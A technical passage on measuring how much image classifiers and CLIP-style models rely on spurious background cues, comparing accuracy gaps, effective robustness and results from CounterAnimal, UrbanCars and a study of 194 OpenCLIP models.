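Bell and colleagues recommend that anyone with a new dataset calculate its $K$ and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. This rule did at least as well as two ways of averaging over benchmarks on five of the eight datasets they tried, including one tie. Eight datasets are too few to establish the rule. Bell and colleagues also say that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, despite its high $K$, because its gender labels are binary.

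ImageNetBG, the only benchmark that failed all three requirements, consists of ImageNet-9's original photographs. It has no background labels, so the training methods use the class labels instead, and it has no minority group of objects on unusual backgrounds. A network could rely heavily on backgrounds and still do well on every class, because nearly every object appears on its usual background. The result therefore doesn't count against ImageNet-9's background gap, which compares Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand and was not tested.

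The 0.7-point figure for ImageNetBG also needs some caution. *Change is Hard* reports that ordinary training has an average accuracy of 88.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% there. If the groups are nine equally large classes and one is 7.4 points below the average, the standard deviation must be at least 2.6 points, so the two papers' figures cannot come from the same set of scores. Both 0.7 and 2.6 points are still far below the variation on Waterbirds.

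## Comparing models by their split accuracy

The gap in accuracy between splits depends on a model's overall accuracy as well as its reliance on the cue. A poor model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on the cue, even when both models are tested on the same photographs, with the same small animals, odd poses and wrong labels.

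### Why a smaller gap can mislead

Each of the three invented models below classifies an image correctly when the evidence for the right class passes a threshold. The evidence varies from image to image along a bell curve, and an unusual background lowers it by half a standard deviation in all three models.

| Model | Easier split | Harder split | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 99.4% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
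| Middling | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| Weak | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 |

The mid-strength model's gap is nine times larger than those of the other two models. The strong model usually has more evidence than it needs, so losing some rarely changes its answer. The weak model is rarely right even with all the evidence, so it has few correct answers to lose.

On CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs with an easy and a hard background for each animal, weaker models can show smaller drops in accuracy than stronger ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-B/32, trained on different amounts of one dataset, DataComp1B. The model trained on the full dataset scored 76.0% on easy photographs and 53.7% on hard ones, a drop of 22.2 points. The model trained on 14 million image-text pairs scored 25.9% and 11.7%, a drop of 14.3 points. With 1.4 million pairs, both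 scores and the drop were close to zero. Judged by the drop alone, this last model would be the most robust, although it recognizes almost nothing. As a share of accuracy on easy photographs, the drop was more than half for the model trained on 14 million pairs and less than a third for the fully trained one.

Training can also close a gap by lowering accuracy on the easier split. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layer of five ImageNet models on the 100 training images per class with the weakest spurious cues. They stopped when the gap fell below 5 points, by which time overall accuracy had fallen by only 1 to 3 points. The same models retrained on randomly chosen images kept their large gaps but were far more accurate on images with strong cues. So part of the gap closed because accuracy on those images fell. This is what we would expect if the models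 had stopped using a helpful cue, but a reader can't tell from the gap alone which split's accuracy changed.

### Effective robustness

*Effective robustness* compares a model with others that are equally accurate on the easier split. For a model $f$ with accuracies $\mathrm{Acc}^{+}(f)$ and $\mathrm{Acc}^{-}(f)$ on the easier and harder splits,

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \mathrm{Acc}^{-}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{Acc}^{+}(f)\right)$$

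Here $\beta$ is a baseline that predicts the second accuracy from the first. Researchers usually obtain it by fitting a line to the scores of many reference models. Suppose the line is $\beta(x) = 1.5x - 55$, with accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Easier split | Harder split | Gap | Prediction for harder split | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 58% | 12 | 50% | +8 |
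| C | 80% | 60% | 20 | 65% | −5 |

Model A has the smallest gap, but only B does better on the harder split than its accuracy on the easier one predicts.

Researchers often fit the line on a *probit scale*, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve with that fraction of the area to its left. On this scale, the accuracies of the strong, middling and weak models in the first table all fall by 0.5, so the models lie on one straight line and have the same effective robustness.

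A model with a score of zero may still rely on the cue. If every reference model relies on water to recognize otters, the line already reflects that reliance, along with any extra difficulty of photographs taken on land. Effective robustness can show that one model loses less accuracy than its peers, but not why the peers lose it.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues compared 89 models on the 357 ImageNet classes for which they had found a spurious cue. For each class they took the ten validation images with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest. Every model did worse on the weak-cue images, by 10 to 30 points, and the two accuracies rose together roughly along a line. Zero-shot CLIP models lay above the line and adversarially trained models lay below it. The researchers describe and plot these departures but give no formula or number for their size. In the introduction they call CLIP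 the most biased of the models, which contradicts their results section.

CLIP's position above the line is mainly evidence about cues that are common in ImageNet's photographs, because those are the cues found by the network that ranked the images. CLIP learned from other pictures and may depend more on different cues.

The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. The correlation between two models' gaps across classes averaged 0.69. These figures support the paper's view that biases come mainly from the training data, but every model labelled the same twenty photographs per class, so part of the agreement must come from the choice of photographs.

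### When the baseline is a curve

A straight baseline makes sense only if ordinary models fall on a straight line. Earlier studies found that they nearly do on a probit scale for many kinds of new test data. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that a spurious correlation bends the line.

They used six datasets and trained 500 models on each by ordinary training (ERM), varying the architecture, the length of training and settings such as the learning rate. In the training data, 90% of the images came from the majority and 10% from the minority. They tested each model on new images with the same mixture and on a second mixture with equal parts of both. If $M$ is a model's accuracy on the majority and $m$ its accuracy on the minority, the two test scores are

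$$\text{accuracy on the training mixture} = 0.9M + 0.1m$$
$$\text{accuracy on the equal mixture} = 0.5M + 0.5m$$

Accuracy on the training mixture and accuracy on the equal mixture are both weighted averages of majority and minority accuracy, so either can rise while minority accuracy falls. Suppose one model scores 80% on the majority and 50% on the minority, and another scores 90% and 45%. The second model is worse on the minority, but it scores higher on both the training mixture (85.5% against 77%) and the equal mixture (67.5% against 65%).

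Liang and colleagues therefore plotted $m$ directly against $M$. Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation: Waterbirds, the cat and dog images from MetaShift, and a selection of images from CIFAR-10. On these, the models lay close to a single upward-bending curve, which the paper calls a "moon shape". Along part of the curve, models with higher majority accuracy had consistently lower minority accuracy. Past a turning point, both accuracies rose. In the other three datasets, the minority was a rare kind of image but had no link to the label. The curve there was slight and became a straight line on a probit scale, while the curves from the datasets with spurious correlations stayed curved.

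They then varied only the correlation. The task was to classify birds, planes, cars and horses as air or land, and the cue was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, 5,000 from each class, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The sets differed only in how strongly vehicles were associated with one class, and the curve bent more as that association grew stronger. Since the class sizes and the numbers of vehicles and animals stayed the same, the correlation itself is the likely cause.

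Liang and colleagues attribute the bend to differences in how strongly models pick up the same spurious correlation. In an extreme case, a model that guesses between two classes scores 50% on both the majority and the minority, one that uses only the background scores 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, and one that uses only the object, perfectly, scores 100% on both. Models that learn the background before the object start near the first point and move towards the second and then the third, so their minority accuracy falls before it rises. The bend also appeared when Liang and colleagues compared only models trained for the same length of time, when they trained without pretraining, and when they used group DRO and two other methods designed for such data.

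A classifier's accuracies don't have to lie on the curve. Choosing at random between two models' answers for each image gives accuracies on the straight line between the two models, which lies above the curve. The 500 models could in principle have filled the space between the curve and such lines, but they did not.

Such a curve distorts effective robustness. Suppose ordinary models follow $m = 50 + (M-70)^2/20$, and an evaluator fits a line to three of them, with majority accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% and minority accuracies of 50%, 55% and 70%. The line predicts 58.3% for the middle model, which is 3.3 points too high. A fourth ordinary model with 95% majority accuracy would have 81.3% minority accuracy, but the line predicts 73.3%. The model would appear to have about 8 points of effective robustness even though it lies on the same curve as the others. Comparing strong new models with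 a line fitted to weaker ones is therefore risky.

Liang and colleagues found a related error in a method that predicts accuracy without labels. The method measures how often two networks give the same answer on the familiar and the new images, on the assumption that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. This assumption held in the datasets without a spurious correlation. With a spurious correlation, agreement on the minority images was higher than accuracy, so the method overestimated accuracy. This can happen because two networks that agree may be making the same mistake, such as calling a duck on grass a landbird.

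### The study of 194 image-text models

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the largest comparison of image-text models on these benchmarks, covering 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public repository. The models belong to 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 24 datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

All the tests were zero-shot. For ImageNet, Sarridis and colleagues used 80 sentence templates per class. For CelebA, they used four hair descriptions for the blond class, such as "golden" and "platinum blonde", and eight for the non-blond class. For UrbanCars, they completed "a photo of a … car" with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars.

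They calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings of the models agree. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

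Larger models were usually better on ImageNet, but size barely predicted worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars, where the background and an added object can both mislead. These models differed in more than size, since larger models also tend to be trained on more data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore picked out 11 sets of models that differ only in size, with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons within these sets, by 2.6 points on average. Its WGA was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

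The UrbanCars average covers 26 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs within the 11 sets, so a set of four models contributes six comparisons and each of its models appears in three. The average decline comes almost entirely from SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, two families trained on Google's WebLI data. Their nine comparisons average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. In all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 sets, the second-smallest model scored between 10 and 48 points lower than the smallest. In the two sets with a third, larger model, that model scored 16 and 35 points higher than the second, so scores did not fall steadily with size.

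Another of the sets includes the MetaCLIP2 model that scored only 31.2% on UrbanCars, more than 55 points below a SigLIP model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. A smaller MetaCLIP2 model at the same 378-pixel resolution scored 76.8% on UrbanCars, although it was slightly worse on ImageNet (82.3% against 83.0%). At 224 pixels, the same increase in model size raised the UrbanCars score from 46.1% to 52.0%.

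Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance in which test images were chosen, since even a group of 100 images would have a margin of error of about ±10 points when accuracy is near 50%. Class bias might explain some of them, because the wording of the descriptions can make a model answer "country" too often. The paper does not give each model's accuracy on the eight groups, which would show whether this happened.

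Sarridis and colleagues report the correlation between model size and accuracy for each type of conflict. It was 0.52 when both cues matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. They conclude that larger models make better use of context. But all four correlations are positive, so larger models did no worse even on the most misleading images. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a model gains. Showing that larger models rely more on context would require comparing how much each model's accuracy drops from the matching images to the misleading ones.

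Prompt wording had some effect on the main result. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the bias tests with the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, while CelebA's barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.49. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, but 0.19 still indicates a weak relation. In the paper's main table, a correlation of 0.19 for image resolution is significant at the 1% level.

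Training dataset size was more consistently related to WGA. The correlation was still 0.41 on UrbanCars, although this partly reflects models that hardly work. Models trained on the smallest dataset averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars, so any comparison that includes them will favour larger datasets.

The study also credits curation, which means filtering web data for well-matched image-text pairs. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, but these are averages over different models. DFNDR-2B was released with the MobileCLIP2 family, which has nearly the same average (80.1%), so the architecture may explain part of the difference.

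Curation looks less helpful in other pairs of datasets. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on CommonPool-1B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size from the same source, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on DataComp-1B scored 28 points higher on CelebA and 23 points higher on ImageNet. Models trained on the curated MetaCLIP-400M averaged 47.5% on UrbanCars, compared with 60.3% for those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-400M. Across seven sets of models that differ only in training data, Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on curated and larger datasets tended to do better. Curation probably helps on UrbanCars, but the gain depends on the kind of filtering and is likely to be well below 25 points.

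### CounterAnimal's comparison of models

In 2024, Wang, Lin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about model size. Among CLIP models trained on LAION2B, accuracy dropped 20.0 points from easy to hard photographs for the ViT-B/16 but only 10.6 for the largest model, ViT-bigG/14. More data alone did not help. The ViT-B/16 lost 16.5 points when trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and 20.0 when trained on LAION2B's two billion, while the larger ViT-L/14 lost 15.1 and 16.0. Training on filtered data reduced the ViT-L/14's drop to 9.4 points with DataComp1B and 10.2 with DFN2B.

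Much of the benefit of size is a general improvement on both splits, which makes gaps hard to compare. From the ViT-B/16 to the ViT-bigG/14, the error rate fell by about half on both the easy split (26.8% to 12.4%) and the hard split (46.8% to 23.0%). The error rate on the hard split was 1.7 times that on the easy split for the smaller model and 1.9 times for the larger. On a probit scale, the drop in accuracy from the easy split to the hard one shrank by less than a quarter, from 0.54 to 0.42. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that their conclusions about size and data quality hold when they use effective robustness.

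The same caution applies to models trained on curated data. A ViT-B/16 trained on DFN2B scored 85.0% on easy photographs and 70.6% on hard ones, and OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 scored almost the same (85.4% and 70.3%). Filtering gave the smaller model the accuracy of a larger one on both splits, but there was no sign of extra robustness.

The paper's most surprising finding was that models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between easy and hard photographs than CLIP models did. The best of them, ConvNeXt-L, lost 7.7 points. This advantage shrinks when the models compared have similar accuracy on easy photographs and CLIP is given better descriptions. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 85.0% on easy photographs and 75.0% on hard ones, and its hard score was nearly 5 points higher than that of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. With 80 descriptions per class, the ViT-L/14 scored 85.8% on easy photographs and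 73.2% on hard ones, and a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION2B scored 86.1% and 75.3%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested two multimodal language models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. They asked "What is the main object in the image?" and checked which of 20 animal names the model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy dropped by 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 with the same 20 names. But MiniGPT-4 scored only 48.0% on easy photographs and LLaVA-1.5 only 40.1%, so they lost 17% and 25% of their correct answers. The CLIP model also lost 17%, so neither language model was more robust in relative terms.

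### Why the two studies disagree about size

The disagreement starts with the models. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested no SigLIP or MetaCLIP2 models, which account for the worst declines on UrbanCars. Both studies tested four sizes of CLIP model trained on LAION2B:

| Model | UrbanCars WGA | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
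| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | 70.0% | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 78.4% | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The largest of the four models did best in both studies. Oddly, the ViT-H/14 lost 24 points on UrbanCars but improved on CounterAnimal. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but for this family the studies conflict less than their summaries suggest.

A model also needs much more detailed knowledge to tell a water ouzel from 999 other classes in CounterAnimal than to tell a sedan from a pickup in UrbanCars. Larger models have more of this knowledge, so they can be more accurate on both of CounterAnimal's splits and show a smaller drop between them without any change in how they use backgrounds. UrbanCars leaves little room for this kind of gain.

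The CLIP model used to choose CounterAnimal's backgrounds was a small one trained on LAION400M, and its weaknesses may be more common in similar models than in large ones. For LAION2B models, the drop shrank by 9.4 points between the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-bigG/14 on CounterAnimal, but by only 4.2 on CounterAnimal-I, where an ImageNet model was used to choose the backgrounds. So the way the backgrounds were chosen may account for a good part of the apparent benefit of size in this family. For OpenAI's models, however, the drop shrank more on CounterAnimal-I (3.0 points from the ViT-B/16 to the ViT-L/14) than on the original (1.4 points).

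The choice of backgrounds affects the comparison with ImageNet models even more. On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet version of the ResNet101 lost 13.6 points and OpenAI's CLIP version lost 19.1. The order reverses on CounterAnimal-I, where the backgrounds were chosen using an ImageNet model, as it does for the ViT-B/16. There, the ImageNet ResNet101 lost 22.9 points and the CLIP version lost 21.0.

The measures also differ, since CounterAnimal's drop is an average over 45 animals and WGA is the accuracy on one group. WGA would make little sense on CounterAnimal, because the worst group would be an animal that the model recognizes poorly on either background. For example, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION400M had its lowest hard-background accuracy, 7.3%, on the hognose snake, but its accuracy on the easy background was only 17.2%. Replacing WGA with a gap on UrbanCars might not reconcile the studies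 either, because the gap would widen for larger models if they gain most where both cues match.

The number of labels seems to matter less, at least within CounterAnimal. When Wang, Lin and colleagues cut the choices from 1,000 names to 20, the accuracy drop changed from 10.6 to 10.5 points for ViT-bigG/14 and from 20.0 to 20.4 for ViT-B/16. However, UrbanCars has only two possible answers, so any cue strong enough to change a model's answer changes it to the class the cue suggests.

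The wording of the class descriptions can change a model's accuracy drop between splits as much as changing its size does. One of OpenAI's larger ResNets, the RN50×16, lost 17.3 points with one description per class and 12.7 with 80. CounterAnimal's main results use one sentence, and those on UrbanCars use three short phrases per class. A model whose text encoder handles either wording poorly will look less robust than it is.

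Both studies found that curated data went with better results overall, and that smaller patches, which let a transformer divide the image more finely, generally did too. Sarridis and colleagues found a lower WGA on UrbanCars with patches 32 pixels wide than with patches 16 pixels wide in six of seven matched pairs, and the average difference over all seven was 6.8 points. On CounterAnimal, ViT-B/32 models had larger drops than ViT-B/16 models with the same training data. The selecting model was also a ViT-B/32, which may have affected this comparison, but on CounterAnimal-I the difference was still about 3 points for three of the four training datasets. For the fourth, LAION400M, the ViT-B/32 had a slightly smaller drop. On CelebA, where a face fills the picture, larger patches did better by 1.6 points.

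### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two models should use the same images, the same list of possible labels and the same method of averaging. The averaging method is easy to overlook, but it can change the result. On CounterAnimal, accuracy drops by 15.1 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 16.0 points for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION2B when each animal class counts equally, but by 16.0 and 21.1 points when each photograph counts equally.

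For zero-shot models, the evaluator should fix the descriptions before looking at any scores, then repeat the test with a second set of descriptions. If the order of two models changes with the wording, the comparison has not shown which one depends less on the cue. Neither the models being compared nor their close relatives should have chosen the splits. If a model did choose the splits, a second version, such as CounterAnimal-I, chosen by a different kind of model shows how much the choice matters.

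Attributing a difference in accuracy to size, data or training method also requires models that differ only in that factor. Public models rarely meet this condition, and even well-matched models have usually been trained only once each. The sudden losses on UrbanCars could be accidents of particular training runs. Training each size several times would show whether they are, but few evaluators can afford to do this for large models.

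With matched images, the evaluator can compare the gaps of two models $f$ and $g$ pair by pair. Using $c_f$ and $c_g$ for whether each model is right on a version of picture $i$, the difference between the gaps is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(c_f(x_i^{+}) - c_f(x_i^{-})\right) - \left(c_g(x_i^{+}) - c_g(x_i^{-})\right)\right]$$

The standard error of $D$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ bracketed values divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This accounts for both models having labelled the same pictures, but $D$ still depends on how accurate each model is, so a report of $D$ should include both accuracies.

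A comparison should therefore report each model's accuracy on every group, with margins of error, and not only a gap or a WGA. If it includes effective robustness, it should name the reference models, show the fitted line or curve, and state whether the new model lies within the range of the fit. Results on more than one benchmark are also useful because rankings can differ between benchmarks. Only six of the 194 models were among the best 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two expected by chance if the rankings were unrelated.
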